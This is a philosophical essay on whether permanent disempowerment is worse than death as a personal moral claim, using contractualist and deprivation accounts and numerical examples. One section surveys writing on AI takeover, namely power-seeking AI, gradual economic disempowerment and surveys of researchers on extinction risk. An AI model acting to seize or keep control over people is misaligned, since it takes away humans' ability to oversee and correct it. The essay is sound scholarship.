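# Permanent Disempowerment Compared with Death as a Personal Claim

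## What is compared: personal claims, death and four grades of disempowerment

Permanent disempowerment means losing control over one's life or society to a power that nobody can realistically remove. That power might be a dynasty, a police state with complete surveillance, or AI systems that humans no longer control, which is the case that has lately drawn the most attention. A person facing permanent disempowerment has a reason to ask others for help, as does a person facing death. When others can help only one of them, it matters whose claim is stronger.

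Ordinary opinion is divided on whether disempowerment is worse than death. Patrick Henry reportedly demanded liberty or death in 1775, and many people have admired that preference since. Yet criminal codes generally punish murder more heavily than kidnapping, and a hostage's family hopes above all that the hostage is alive. Much of the disagreement probably arises because "disempowerment" can mean anything from losing the right to vote to being imprisoned and tortured.

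### Personal claims

A claim here is a person's own moral reason why others should spare them a fate, which philosophers also call a complaint. The idea is central to contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998. Under contractualism, an act is right if it falls under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The person acting must therefore be able to justify the principle to each affected person individually.

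The philosopher Emma Curran explains two restrictions on what counts as a reasonable rejection in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. First, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, so they cannot object that it lowers the world's total well-being. Second, the agent may not add different people's complaints together. The agent must instead make pairwise comparisons between rival complaints, which are complaints that cannot both be satisfied. Suppose the choice is between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one other person from death. The agent compares each headache with the death separately, and the headache is far lighter every time.

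The refusal to add needs some defence, since two pains are usually worse than one. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, uses a case called Late Train. A bystander can stop a driverless train before it kills an unconscious man on the track, but stopping it will make every passenger late. If delays add up at all, then with enough passengers the total inconvenience exceeds the harm of one death, yet it still seems plainly wrong to let the man die. One explanation, which goes back to John Rawls and Robert Nozick, is that persons are separate. Nobody experiences the sum of the delays, so nobody can complain of that total. Frances Kamm adds that weighing trivial losses against a life fails to take seriously what the man stands to lose.

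Some theories reject a complete ban on adding different people's claims together. They let ten people facing quadriplegia outweigh one person facing death, on the ground that quadriplegia is serious enough to be relevant to a death claim. Whether disempowerment is also serious enough is a question for the cases on rescue and self-defence. The two fates have to be ranked first, because theories that add some claims and theories that add none both require comparing one person's claim with another's.

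Pairwise comparison also excludes the size of the future, which dominates most discussion of extinction. Extinction prevents every later generation from being born, while permanent disempowerment allows later generations to be born into subjection. These facts may matter enormously, but no living person can cite them on her own behalf, so they do not affect how her claim compares with her neighbour's.

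Curran makes the strength of a complaint depend on how much a policy changes the person's well-being, and this deserves more suspicion. It is harmless for headaches and train delays, but for subjection it comes close to deciding the matter in advance, because a woman who lives as happily under a ruler who can't be removed as she did before would have no claim. She may indeed have none. But being permanently at someone else's mercy may be something that happens to her and gives her a valid personal reason to object, whether or not it makes her life go worse. We should therefore keep the seriousness of a claim, meaning how strongly it counts against another single person's claim, separate from loss of well-being until someone has argued that they coincide.

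### Harm, wrong and rescue

"Which is worse, death or subjection?" can mean at least three things. The question can be about harm (which fate is worse for the person who suffers it), wrong (which treatment is the greater injustice to that person), or rescue (whose claim is stronger when a third party can help only one of two people).

A person can suffer a harm or a wrong without the other. If lightning kills one man and a murderer kills another of the same age with the same prospects, both suffer the same harm, but only the murderer's victim is wronged. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if no harm ever results.

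The strength of a claim to rescue does not exactly follow either the wrong a person has suffered or the harm they face. If two swimmers are drowning, one who slipped off the pier and one who was pushed, a lifeguard who can reach only one has no obvious reason to prefer the one who was pushed. Having suffered a wrong therefore seems to add little to a claim to rescue, at least when the loss is the same. Greater harm does not settle the matter either. If a hospital has one dose of a drug and two dying patients, one who would live another 50 years with it and one who would live another 40, the first loses more by dying, but many people would still toss a coin.

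This matters because people arguing about subjection switch between the three. For example, someone might show that enslaving a person is a deeper insult than killing them and conclude that the slave should be rescued first, or show that death takes more from a person than servitude does and conclude that killing must be the graver wrong. Each conclusion needs a further premise, which is usually the contentious part.

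### Below, beside or above

If the claim against permanent disempowerment ranks *below* the claim against death, a rescuer who can save one person from death or a different person from disempowerment must prevent the death, even if the other person's subjection will last for decades. If the ranking holds for harm as well, a person who must choose between the two fates for herself does better to submit. And a policy that replaces some chance of death with an equal chance of disempowerment is an improvement for everyone it covers. The lower ranking doesn't make disempowerment a small matter, since quadriplegia also ranks below death on most views and is still among the worst things that can happen to anyone.

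Ranking the two claims *beside* each other, as equally strong, is less moderate than it sounds. If one person faces disempowerment and another faces death, a rescuer who can save only one may toss a coin. If two people face disempowerment and one faces death, the rescuer should plausibly save the two, letting one person die so that two others can keep their freedom. Curran notes that contractualists have found ways to favour saving the greater number of people from equally serious harms without adding up their complaints. On a looser version of this ranking, the claims are only roughly comparable and neither clearly beats the other. That version is easier to believe, since exact equality would vanish if the period of subjection were a year shorter, but it gives a rescuer less guidance.

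Anyone who ranks disempowerment *above* death must hold that a rescuer should let one person die in order to free another who would otherwise have gone on living. If the ranking concerns harm, it also implies that the disempowered person's life is below the neutral level, the quality of life at which continuing to live is neither better nor worse for a person than dying. Dying would then be better for her, and friends with no hope of freeing her would have reason to wish for it on her behalf. If the ranking concerns only wrong, it has no such implication, because one can think that an enslaver wrongs his victim more than a killer would and also that the victim's life is well worth keeping.

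Nothing requires the same answer for harm, wrong and rescue, or the same answer for every form that disempowerment can take.

### How writing on AI raises the question

Philosophers could compare permanent disempowerment with death without considering AI. The comparison comes up so often now because writers on AI takeover tend to describe extinction and permanent disempowerment as two versions of one disaster.

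In the influential paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He gave 40% to the fifth premise, that power-seeking by AI systems with the wrong objectives will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He gave 95% to the sixth, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all six probabilities gave about 5% for such a catastrophe by 2070, an estimate he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

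The 95% is about whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, not how it compares with death. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilization could realistically take. An event could do that while every living person got on well. He also allows that if the AI systems went on to create a good future, their takeover would reduce the value of the future much less, and perhaps that of the present as well. His category of disempowerment includes extinction, but also peaceful routes such as AI systems supplying valuable goods and services, so the same premise covers both people who die and people who live in comfort.

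Disempowerment can also happen gradually, without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could occur. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people vote and shop, and partly because neither can function without human work. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work instead, people no longer get their purchasing power from wages. A government funded by taxes on AI profits loses much of its incentive to give citizens representation. Companies that gain from the change can spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes further change harder to resist. By the end of the process, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", which is the paper's definition of disempowerment.

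Within the economy, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may stay rich, perhaps through a universal basic income, while their share of economic influence shrinks towards zero. Under absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. The distinction matters greatly for a theory of personal claims, because a relatively disempowered person might live better than most people do today, while an absolutely disempowered person might starve, and her claim against disempowerment would then be a claim against death. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment with good living standards as a huge loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. This too is a loss to humanity, and how much of it falls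 on any one person remains to be worked out.

The most exacting definition of permanent disempowerment comes from Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). It requires that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and that realistic means of restoring it are permanently absent. Heavy dependence on AI does not qualify, nor does a temporary handover of decisions or a poor chance of recovery. People have meaningful influence if they can shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates, even if they do not supervise every machine. They could lose this influence and still survive and prosper materially.

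Sienicki and Sienicki treat human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as distinct endpoints, which is more careful than most of the literature. Their scheme also shows how far an existential ranking can diverge from a personal one. It includes a large, healthy and permanently powerless population but excludes a catastrophe with an extraordinary death toll if the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves. Few people choosing for themselves would rank a comfortable life in that population as worse than a high chance of dying in the catastrophe.

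They also concede that their notion of agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people. This matters because a personal claim has to rest on what happens to the individual, which humanity's loss of control does not by itself determine. Humanity could keep full control of its future through a council of a dozen people, and everybody else would be as powerless as they would be under the machines. An ordinary voter in a large democracy has very little influence to lose.

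Surveys have combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in a single question. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some of the researchers to estimate the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The median was 10% when the question specified human inability to control advanced AI, and 5% when it was limited to the next hundred years.

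The word "similarly" is ambiguous. It can be read as asserting that permanent disempowerment is about as severe as extinction, which is the point in dispute, or as limiting the question to kinds of disempowerment that are as severe as extinction. On the second reading, each respondent has to judge which kinds are that severe before answering. A researcher who thinks comfortable powerlessness is nearly as bad as extinction includes it in her estimate, while a colleague who thinks only torture comes close leaves it out. They may have identical expectations about what AI will do and still report different numbers, and readers can't tell from the published figures which outcomes each of them counted. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues describe the answers as concerning outcomes "as bad as human extinction", without mentioning that respondents may have judged this differently.

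Those figures are now three years old. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a newer wave of the survey, from 2024. The 2023 survey's phrase also appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports an adapted version of the question put to the audience of an event at Harvard. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. The audience was self-selected, so this high number is weak evidence of wider opinion, but its members, like the researchers, gave one probability for extinction and disempowerment together.

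### Four grades of disempowerment

Since a claim belongs to a person, this section divides disempowerment into four grades based on what a person's life is like under each. Real regimes would mix these grades, and a person might pass through several in one lifetime.

**Political exclusion** leaves people's private lives as they were but takes away any say in how society is run. A schoolteacher, for example, keeps her flat, her job and her choir, but there are no more elections. An AI administration sets the taxes and writes the laws. She may send it letters, but it doesn't have to read them. It never interferes with her friendships, beliefs or choice of work.

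Under **benign control** the ruler treats people well but could interfere in any part of their lives at will. For example, a man asks the system that runs his city for permission to marry, change his trade and move to the coast, and it grants each request within the hour. But it could have refused any of them without giving a reason, it could revoke all three permissions tomorrow, and he has no court to appeal to. His days may be more pleasant than the schoolteacher's, but no part of his life is secure in the way her private sphere is.

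**Servitude** means that the ruler forces people to live and work as directed, but their lives may still contain more good than bad. For example, a woman works on a maintenance crew at a power station. Her overseers chose her job, hours and dormitory, and guards stop her from leaving the district. She has close friends on the crew, plays cards most evenings and sees her son on Sundays. If asked, she might well say she is glad to be alive.

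**Torment** is captivity in which life contains more bad than good. For example, captors keep a man in a cell and use him for experiments. He is in pain on most days and sees nobody who cares about him. The captors watch him closely enough to prevent his suicide.

The grades are ordered by how badly the person's life is likely to go. This order may not match how gravely the person is wronged, and the two are most likely to differ over benign control. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would mostly fall under political exclusion, but it is also close to benign control. The survey phrase covers all four grades or only torment, depending on the respondent.

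### The standard example

Suppose a person aged 30 has 50 good years ahead. One unit is the value of each such year to that person, and zero is the neutral level. The deprivation account holds that death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes from them, so on this account death at 30 is a loss of 50 units.

Disempowerment leaves the 50 years in place but changes what they are worth. A year of torment is by definition worth less than zero. A year of the servitude described above is worth somewhere between zero and 1. A year of political exclusion is presumably worth close to 1, at least for someone with little interest in politics. Benign control is harder to value. If only how a life feels counts, each year is worth at least 1 to the man by the coast. Those who think his situation is terrible must either deny that well-being depends only on how life feels or say that his claim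 rests on something other than well-being.

The example is artificial, since nobody's years are all equally good, nobody knows at 30 how many remain, and nobody can measure a unit of this sort. But it keeps the two people alike. When a rescuer must choose between a 30-year-old who will die and a 30-year-old who will live in permanent subjection, any difference in their claims has to come from their fates.

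It also treats both fates as certain, whereas writers on AI discuss dangers that may or may not happen. Curran studies how risk weakens claims. In one of her cases, a donor can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI security research that cuts the risk of a fatal catastrophe for 100 million people from one in a million to five in ten million. The research would save 50 lives in expectation. But Curran discounts each person's claim according to how much the donation reduces that person's risk, and a claim to a one-in-two-million reduction is tiny compared with a patient's claim to escape near-certain death. She uses this to argue against longtermism, the view that improving the far future should often take priority. The discount applies to claims against disempowerment in the same way. If death and disempowerment are equally probable, it multiplies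 both claims by the same factor, so whichever was more serious under certainty remains more serious.

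## The deprivation account: what each fate takes away

In the standard example, death at 30 counts as a loss of 50 units because it takes 50 good years from a person. Measuring death this way needs a defence, since the person who loses the years is no longer there to miss them. Nagel (1970) gave the defence that most later writers build on in *Death*. He argued that if death is bad, it is bad because of what it takes away, not because being dead is unpleasant. Shakespeare has been dead three centuries longer than Proust, but nobody thinks that makes his death worse. Almost everyone would also be indifferent between dying today and falling into a coma today that ends in death 20 years later. People value experience and activity, and more of these is better than less, so Keats, who died at 25, lost more than Tolstoy, who died at 82.

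Fred Feldman turned the idea into a formula, which Draper (1999) quotes and criticizes in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*. The value of an event for a person equals the value of the life she would lead if it happens minus the value of the life she would lead if it doesn't. Feldman imagines dying in a plane crash on the way to Europe. His whole life would then be worth 500 units to him. If he arrived safely and lived to enjoy his retirement, it would be worth 1,100, so the crash has a value of −600. Luper (2009) explains, in a review of Ben Bradley's book *Well-Being and Death* that has the same title, that Bradley uses nearly the same formula. Bradley compares the event with what happens in the closest possible world where it does not occur, meaning the world that is otherwise most like ours.

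### The Epicurean objection

Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies. He reasoned that good and evil require sensation, which death ends, and that we never exist at the same time as our death. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, restates this as an argument with three premises. The first is that nothing is bad for a person unless he can experience it at some point. The second is that he can experience only what begins while he is alive, and the third is that being dead does not begin while he is alive. It follows that being dead is not bad for him, although dying may be, because people experience dying. McMahan (1988), in *Death and the Value of Life*, calls the underlying assumption the Existence Requirement: a person can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs.

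If Epicurus was right, almost any painful disempowerment is a greater harm than death, since any amount of pain is worse than nothing. The woman on the maintenance crew suffers whenever a guard stops her at the district boundary, and that alone would make her fate worse than a dead person's. Even the schoolteacher's irritation on what used to be election day would be worse for her than dying would be for her neighbour. Only control so gentle that nobody ever minded it might be no worse than death. But we learn little from this about how bad subjection is, because by the same reasoning a toothache is also worse than death.

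Epicureanism doesn't support the claim that a tormented person would be better off dead, either. *Is it Possible to Be Better Off Dead?* considers physician-assisted suicide and concludes that death cannot be good for anyone, because nobody is left to enjoy the benefit. An Epicurean must therefore hold that the captive in the cell suffers something much worse than death, yet would not benefit from dying.

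Nagel replies that misfortunes don't have to be experiences. A man whose friends ridicule him in secret and treat him politely to his face is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Rosenbaum answers that the man could have found out, which is all his own premise requires, whereas nobody can experience being dead. Another of Nagel's cases is harder to answer. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies the few desires he has left. He doesn't mind, and nobody pitied him when he was in much the same condition at three months old. We pity him now because of the contrast with the life he could have had. An Epicurean can point out that the injury, unlike death, happens to a living man, but the contrast makes the injury a misfortune, and death involves the same contrast.

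Broome's reply in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* concedes more to Epicurus and is stronger for it. Even if all good and evil consists in sensation, and there is no time at which death harms anyone, harm is still a comparison between two whole lives, the one a person has and the longer one she would have had. In Broome's analogy, a publisher cuts the last chapter of a book, and the book loses 6,000 words although no page loses any. In the same way, a life can lose 50 years of good sensations although no moment in it gets worse. An Epicurean may reserve the word "bad" for what people can experience, but he has to admit that the longer life contains more of what he himself thinks good, and that is reason enough to want to be rescued.

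Deprivationists disagree about when death harms people. Bradley holds that the dead have a well-being level of zero, which makes them worse off at every time when they would otherwise have been living well. Luper objects that a shoe also receives neither goods nor evils, yet has no well-being level at all. Bramble (2014), in *Whole-Life Welfarism*, also rejects Bradley's view and compares whole lives, as Broome does. Injuries make people worse off at particular times, and Bramble worries that if death is bad for a different kind of reason, there may be no way to tell whether a given injury is worse than a given death. He therefore judges both by how they affect the value of the life as a whole. Subjection, like an injury, spoils days that a person lives through, so comparing it with death requires the same measure.

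### One formula for both fates

On that measure, the loss from either fate equals the value of the life a person would have had minus the value of the life she gets. The years she has already lived belong to both lives, so they cancel out. Suppose she would have had *n* more years at a quality of 1, and under disempowerment she gets *m* years at an average quality of *q*. Then:

- loss from death = *n*
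- loss from disempowerment = *n* − *mq*

Death is the greater loss by *mq*, the value of the years she would live under disempowerment. So if two people have the same prospects, the one facing disempowerment would lose more only if *q* is negative, meaning her remaining life would fall below the neutral level.

In the standard example, both *n* and *m* are 50. At a yearly quality of 0.4, a reasonable figure for servitude, the disempowered years are worth 20 units, so the person loses 30, compared with 50 for death. At a quality of 0 she loses 50, the same as in death. At −0.2 she loses 60, because she misses 50 good years and instead lives through bad years worth −10 units. With political exclusion, at a quality of 0.95, she would lose only 2.5.

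The comparison between the two fates depends on equal prospects. A man of 70 with 10 good years ahead loses 10 units by dying, while a 30-year-old who faces servitude at 0.4 loses 30. Her loss is three times his, even though she will be glad to be alive and he will be dead. This comparison of harm follows from the formula, but anyone who would toss a coin between two dying patients with different life expectancies will doubt that it settles whom to rescue.

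The result also depends on adding up the years. Broome calls this the total theory and points out that it needs a fixed zero, because an extra year improves a life only if the year is worth more than zero. He describes several rival theories without choosing between them, and some of them reverse the ranking. On the average theory, the value of a life is the average quality of its moments. If someone has lived 30 years at a quality of 1, then 50 more years of servitude at 0.4 would lower her average from 1 to 0.625, so servitude would be worse for her than death. But 50 more years of freedom at 0.9 would also lower her average, and it is very hard to believe that she would be better off dying at 30.

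Another rival view counts improvement and decline in addition to the total. Broome's version multiplies every change in quality by a weight, *b*, and adds the result. A person who falls from 1 to 0.4 and stays there suffers one decline of 0.6, so her 50 years of servitude contribute 20 − 0.6*b*. Those years are worse than death only if *b* is more than about 33. The fall would then have to be as bad as losing 20 good years, in addition to the poor quality of the years after it. Some people may believe this about enslavement, but it is a large claim that needs an argument.

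People also disagree about how bad a year has to be to fall below zero. When Nagel revised his essay, he added that experience has a value of its own, apart from the good and bad things it contains, and that this value is "emphatically positive". If experience alone is worth 0.3 a year, a year whose contents come to −0.2 is still worth 0.1. Fifty such years are worth 5 units, a loss of 45, which is less than the loss from death. The testimony of people who have lived near the neutral level is relevant, but Nagel's essay doesn't draw on it. Broome adds that there may sometimes be no determinate answer to whether prolonging a life at some cost in quality is good or bad. This is probably true of some lives in servitude.

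### What a year of subjection is worth

The formula needs a value for the quality of each year, and theories of well-being disagree about what makes a year good. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain. Desire theories count how far people get what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and perhaps freedom, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Bramble shows that death, sickness and injury can each make a whole life worse on any leading theory. The theories disagree more about subjection, as these rough values for one year show.

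| Grade | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political exclusion | About 1 | About 1, but less for someone who cares about politics | Slightly below 1 if self-government is on the list |
| Benign control | 1 or more | About 1, but less for someone who wants to be nobody's subject | Clearly below 1 if freedom is on the list |
| Servitude | From just above 0 to nearly 1, depending on how she feels | Low at first, higher if her wants shrink to fit | Low, though she keeps her friends and her son |
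| Torment | Below 0 | Below 0 | Below 0 |

Benign control produces the widest disagreement because, on hedonism, the man by the coast loses nothing if he is as cheerful as before. Nagel's brain-injured adult is a good reason to doubt hedonism. He too has a custodian who meets all his wants, and a hedonist would have to say he is doing well as long as he is content. If he has suffered a severe misfortune, something other than pleasure matters. But the case supports only a modest conclusion about benign control, since the man by the coast still has his mind, his marriage and his trade. Nagel also says the severity of the injury approaches that of death, so on this view even a man who has lost nearly everything except contentment is close to the neutral level, not below it.

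Hedonists can give some weight to the loss of control. *Epicurus on pleasure, a complete life, and death* (Voorhoeve 2018) defends an Epicurean view that values pleasures more when people produce them by using their reason and establishing control. Pleasures that a ruler hands out might then be worth less than pleasures people arrange for themselves. How much less depends on which kind of control matters, because a captive can control his thoughts but not his working day.

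Under desire theories, the loss varies from person to person. If well-being is the balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, political exclusion greatly harms a lifelong campaigner but barely harms her apolitical sister. Servitude frustrates the maintenance worker's desires to choose her job and to travel, but after ten years she may stop wanting these things. Her quality of life each year then rises, but the weaker her ties to that later self, the less its satisfaction may matter to her now.

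Bramble also describes a version that doesn't use yearly values. On this version, one life is better for a person than another if, after experiencing both from the inside, she would prefer it to have been hers. The maintenance worker would compare a life that stops at 30 with one that goes on for 50 years at the power station. If Patrick Henry would have chosen the shorter life after experiencing both, subjection was worse than death for him, though it could still be better than death for someone else.

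If freedom is one good among several, taking it away leaves friendship, knowledge and enjoyment in place, so a year of subjection still has positive value. This holds even on objective-list theories, which seem the most favourable to ranking subjection as worse than death because they can count freedom directly. Lacking a good is different from suffering an evil. Someone who never hears music misses something valuable every year, but her years are still well worth living.

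A defender of the list who puts an otherwise pleasant year below the neutral level must argue either that subjection is bad in itself, and bad enough to outweigh everything else in the year, or that other goods lose their value without freedom. The second claim is somewhat plausible for achievement, since a bridge that a crew builds under orders may not count as the crew's own achievement. It is much less plausible for friendship, since the worker's evenings playing cards with her friends do not seem worthless just because guards chose the dormitory. Any remaining objection to benign control may not be about well-being.

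### A loss compared with what?

So far we have compared each fate with 50 more years of ordinary life. Advanced AI might make much longer lives possible, and then the size of a loss depends heavily on which alternative we compare it with.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to arrive. He considers only the interests of existing people. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they have an average of 40 years left, which is global life expectancy of about 73 minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of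 killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon.

This simple model has only two outcomes, death and success. Bostrom later multiplies the years by their quality, but he assumes that the quality is positive, so even the extended formula cannot represent a life worse than death. Elsewhere he lists subjection as a possible danger of pausing AI, because enforcing a pause might require a control apparatus that pushes the future toward totalitarianism. He does not quantify this danger.

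We can add disempowerment to the model ourselves. Suppose AI systems take control, cure ageing and keep people alive for 1,400 years at a quality of 0.1. Such a life is worth 140 units, which is more than the 40 units people could expect without AI but 1,260 fewer than they would get from success.

| Compared with | Loss from death | Loss from disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Life without superintelligence (40) | 40 | None (a gain of 100) |
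| Successful superintelligence (1,400) | 1,400 | 1,260 |

Death is worse by 140 units in both rows, because the value of the disempowered life doesn't depend on what we compare it with. But the complaint against disempowerment does depend on the comparison. Compared with life without AI, the disempowered person has gained 100 units, so she has no complaint about her welfare, while someone whom the launch kills has lost 40. Compared with success, she has lost 90% as much as the dead person, so their complaints are nearly equal.

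One could object to the second row that nobody is entitled to expect 1,400 years, and Draper's criticism of Feldman supports this objection. Draper points out that by Feldman's formula he suffers an enormous loss every day he fails to find Aladdin's lamp, but this is no misfortune and merits no distress. Missing a trip to Barcelona with friends because of jury duty is a far smaller loss, but it is a misfortune because he was very likely to go. Draper thinks a great deal depends on how likely the benefit was. Losing an ordinary lottery is not a misfortune, but he is inclined to say that losing a sweepstake with a one-in-three chance of a million dollars would be.

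Nagel worried about the same problem but leaned the other way, toward counting death after a normal lifespan as a misfortune. Blindness is no misfortune for a mole, and perhaps a short life is likewise no misfortune for a human. But he wrote that if people normally lived for a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are it may just be a more widespread one. His reason was that a person's future seems open-ended from the inside, whatever the usual lifespan is.

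For personal claims, it is better to choose the baseline by looking at the decision someone is actually making. Broome notes that decisions only require us to compare the available options, not to work out what "would have" happened. If a government is deciding whether to launch superintelligence at all, the alternative is 40 more ordinary years, so the first row applies. If engineers have a safe design ready but release one that will rule over people, the alternative is success, and each subjected person can complain of losing 1,260 units. Failing to stumble on Aladdin's lamp gives nobody a complaint, but that no longer seems like a good comparison here, because the engineers are more like someone who has the lamp and chooses to break it.

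The quality assumption also changes which risks look acceptable. If the only possible outcomes were death and 1,400 years at a quality of 0.1, launching would still be worth it for the average person unless the chance of death was above 71%. If the possible outcomes were instead success and 1,400 years of torment at −1, launching would be worth it only if the chance of torment was below 49%, compared with 97% when the danger is death. Over a very long life, slight goods add up to more than the good in an ordinary lifetime, and evils accumulate in the same way.

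Many people will distrust the first of those results, and its weak point is probably the assumption that every year counts equally. Bostrom himself considers a curve on which added years are worth less the more years a person already has. On the moderate curve he takes from health economics, 140 units are about two and a half times as valuable as 40, instead of three and a half times, so the disempowered person is still ahead. MacLean (2024) goes much further, arguing that the value of a life depends on its meaning, on what a person achieves and on how well she lives up to her ideals, so that for most people who reach a reasonable age, living longer adds nothing.

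Bostrom discusses a similar view, the "full cup", on which dying before about 70 is bad but years after that add little. He rejects it because old age now brings illness, loneliness and decline, which could explain why extra years seem worth so little. This reply is fair for healthy years in a good world, but much less convincing for centuries of subjection at a quality of 0.1. If only the first 40 of the 1,400 years count, the disempowered life is worth 4 units. The subjected person has lost 36 of the 40 units she could have expected without AI, so she does have a serious complaint against the launch.

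## The time-relative interest account: how age and adaptation change the ranking

On Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account, a lost future counts for less the weaker the psychological ties between the person now and the person who would have lived it. A good year at 79 can therefore matter less to a woman of 30 than a good year at 31, whereas adding up years counts them equally. Subjection can last for decades and change people along the way, so the account could alter how subjection compares with death.

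### The ties that give people a stake in their future

McMahan's *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* (2023) starts from Division, a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A man's body is dying. His two identical brothers have working bodies, but both have lost their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon moves one of the man's hemispheres into each brother's head. People can live with only one hemisphere, so if the surgeon had destroyed one and transplanted the other, the man would apparently have survived in a new body. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two people and he was one. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist, but that the operation preserves most of what makes survival worth wanting. If so, identity is not what gives people a self-interested reason to care about a future life.

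McMahan thinks a person's reason to care about their own future comes from three relations that normally accompany identity. Psychological connections are direct links, such as remembering an experience or keeping a belief. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links, which can connect a woman of 80 to herself at eight even if she has forgotten being that age. Continuity of consciousness is just the survival of the capacity for consciousness. Parfit came to think that being replaced by a perfect replica would be as good as surviving, but McMahan requires that the same brain keep working.

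Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these ties can vary in strength. McMahan therefore makes the strength of a person's present interest depend on the size of the benefit or harm when it occurs and on how strongly she is now tied to her future self at that time. He gives no exact formula, but the simplest is to multiply the two. If a future year is worth 1 unit and her ties to herself in that year have a strength of 0.5, her present interest in it is 0.5.

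### Why McMahan rejected the simple account

If the badness of death depends only on how much good life it takes, the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist. If we begin to exist before birth, as most people believe, a fetus that dies would suffer a greater misfortune than a teenager who dies. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering* (2019), finds this very hard to believe. He adds that it would distort health policy by giving fetuses of about 28 weeks priority over a larger number of ten-year-olds. On his own account, the fetus loses a long life but has almost no ties to it, so its interest in living is weak.

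In *The Worst Time to Die*, Bradley (2008) defends the view that death is typically worse the earlier it comes. McMahan had argued that if this were so, it would be profoundly important to prevent people from coming into existence if they would die within seconds. Bradley replies that preventing a harm is pointless when doing so can't give the victim the goods that the harm would take away. If a doctor cures a man and a different disease kills him ten years later, his death deprives him of further life, but he can hardly complain about the cure.

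Millum (2015) accepts Bradley's reply in *Age and Death* but argues that miscarriage makes a better case against the simple view. The United States had about 1.1 million miscarriages and stillbirths in 2008, compared with 2.5 million other deaths. Yet the National Institutes of Health gave its child-health institute only about $1.3 billion of its almost $31 billion budget, and only a small fraction of that went to preventing miscarriage. People who thought that a fetus loses more by dying than a teenager does would demand far more research into preventing miscarriage.

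Low spending on miscarriage is weaker evidence than it looks. McKerlie's (2005) review of McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing*, which shares the book's title, discusses another explanation that McMahan himself mentions. People may not regard a baby as the kind of being whose loss can be tragic, however large the loss is. Low spending would then be evidence of the status people give a fetus, but little evidence of how much the fetus loses. It also doesn't show how fast ties fade in adults.

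### Fading ties in an adult

Suppose a 30-year-old's ties to her future fade continuously at 4% a year, so that a year *t* years away counts for e^(−0.04*t*) of its full value. The ties fall to half strength after about 17 years and to about 14% after 50. The 4% rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast such ties fade.

Her 50 good years now add up to (1 − e^(−2)) ÷ 0.04, or about 21.6 units, which is the strength of her interest in not dying. Servitude at a constant quality of 0.4 would leave her with 40% of those units, a loss of 13.0. Without fading, the losses were 50 for death and 30 for servitude. Both have shrunk by the same proportion, so servitude is still 60% as bad as death.

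The proportion changes if the hardship comes first. A conquest might bring ten years of camps and hunger at a quality of −1, followed by 40 years of settled subjection at 0.5. Without fading, those 50 years are worth −10 + 20 = 10 units, so she loses 40 by living through them and 50 by dying. With fading, the first ten years count for −8.24 units and the next 40 for 6.69. Together they are worth −1.55 to her now, so she loses about 23.2 by living through them and 21.6 by dying.

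| What happens to the 30-year-old | Loss without fading | Loss with 4% fading |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 50 | 21.6 |
| 50 years at 0.4 | 30 | 13.0 |
| Ten years at −1, then 40 at 0.5 | 40 | 23.2 |
| 40 years at 0.5, then ten at −1 | 40 | 13.3 |

She can have more reason to avoid a life than to avoid death, even if that life is worth living overall. If the rate is above about 3% a year, she has more reason to avoid death.

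John Broome regards results like this as a defect, and he raises a problem for each of two interpretations of the account. In one, a life in three stages with the values 1, −1 and 4 is better than a life with the values 1, 1 and 1, which is better than a life that ends after the first stage. Yet at the end of the first stage, a person with weak enough ties to the third has an interest in dying at once. On the account, the shortest life then seems to rank above the best one, which completes a circle. McMahan answers that the first two comparisons are about how good whole lives are, while the third is about what a person has an interest in at one moment, so there is a circle only if we confuse the two.

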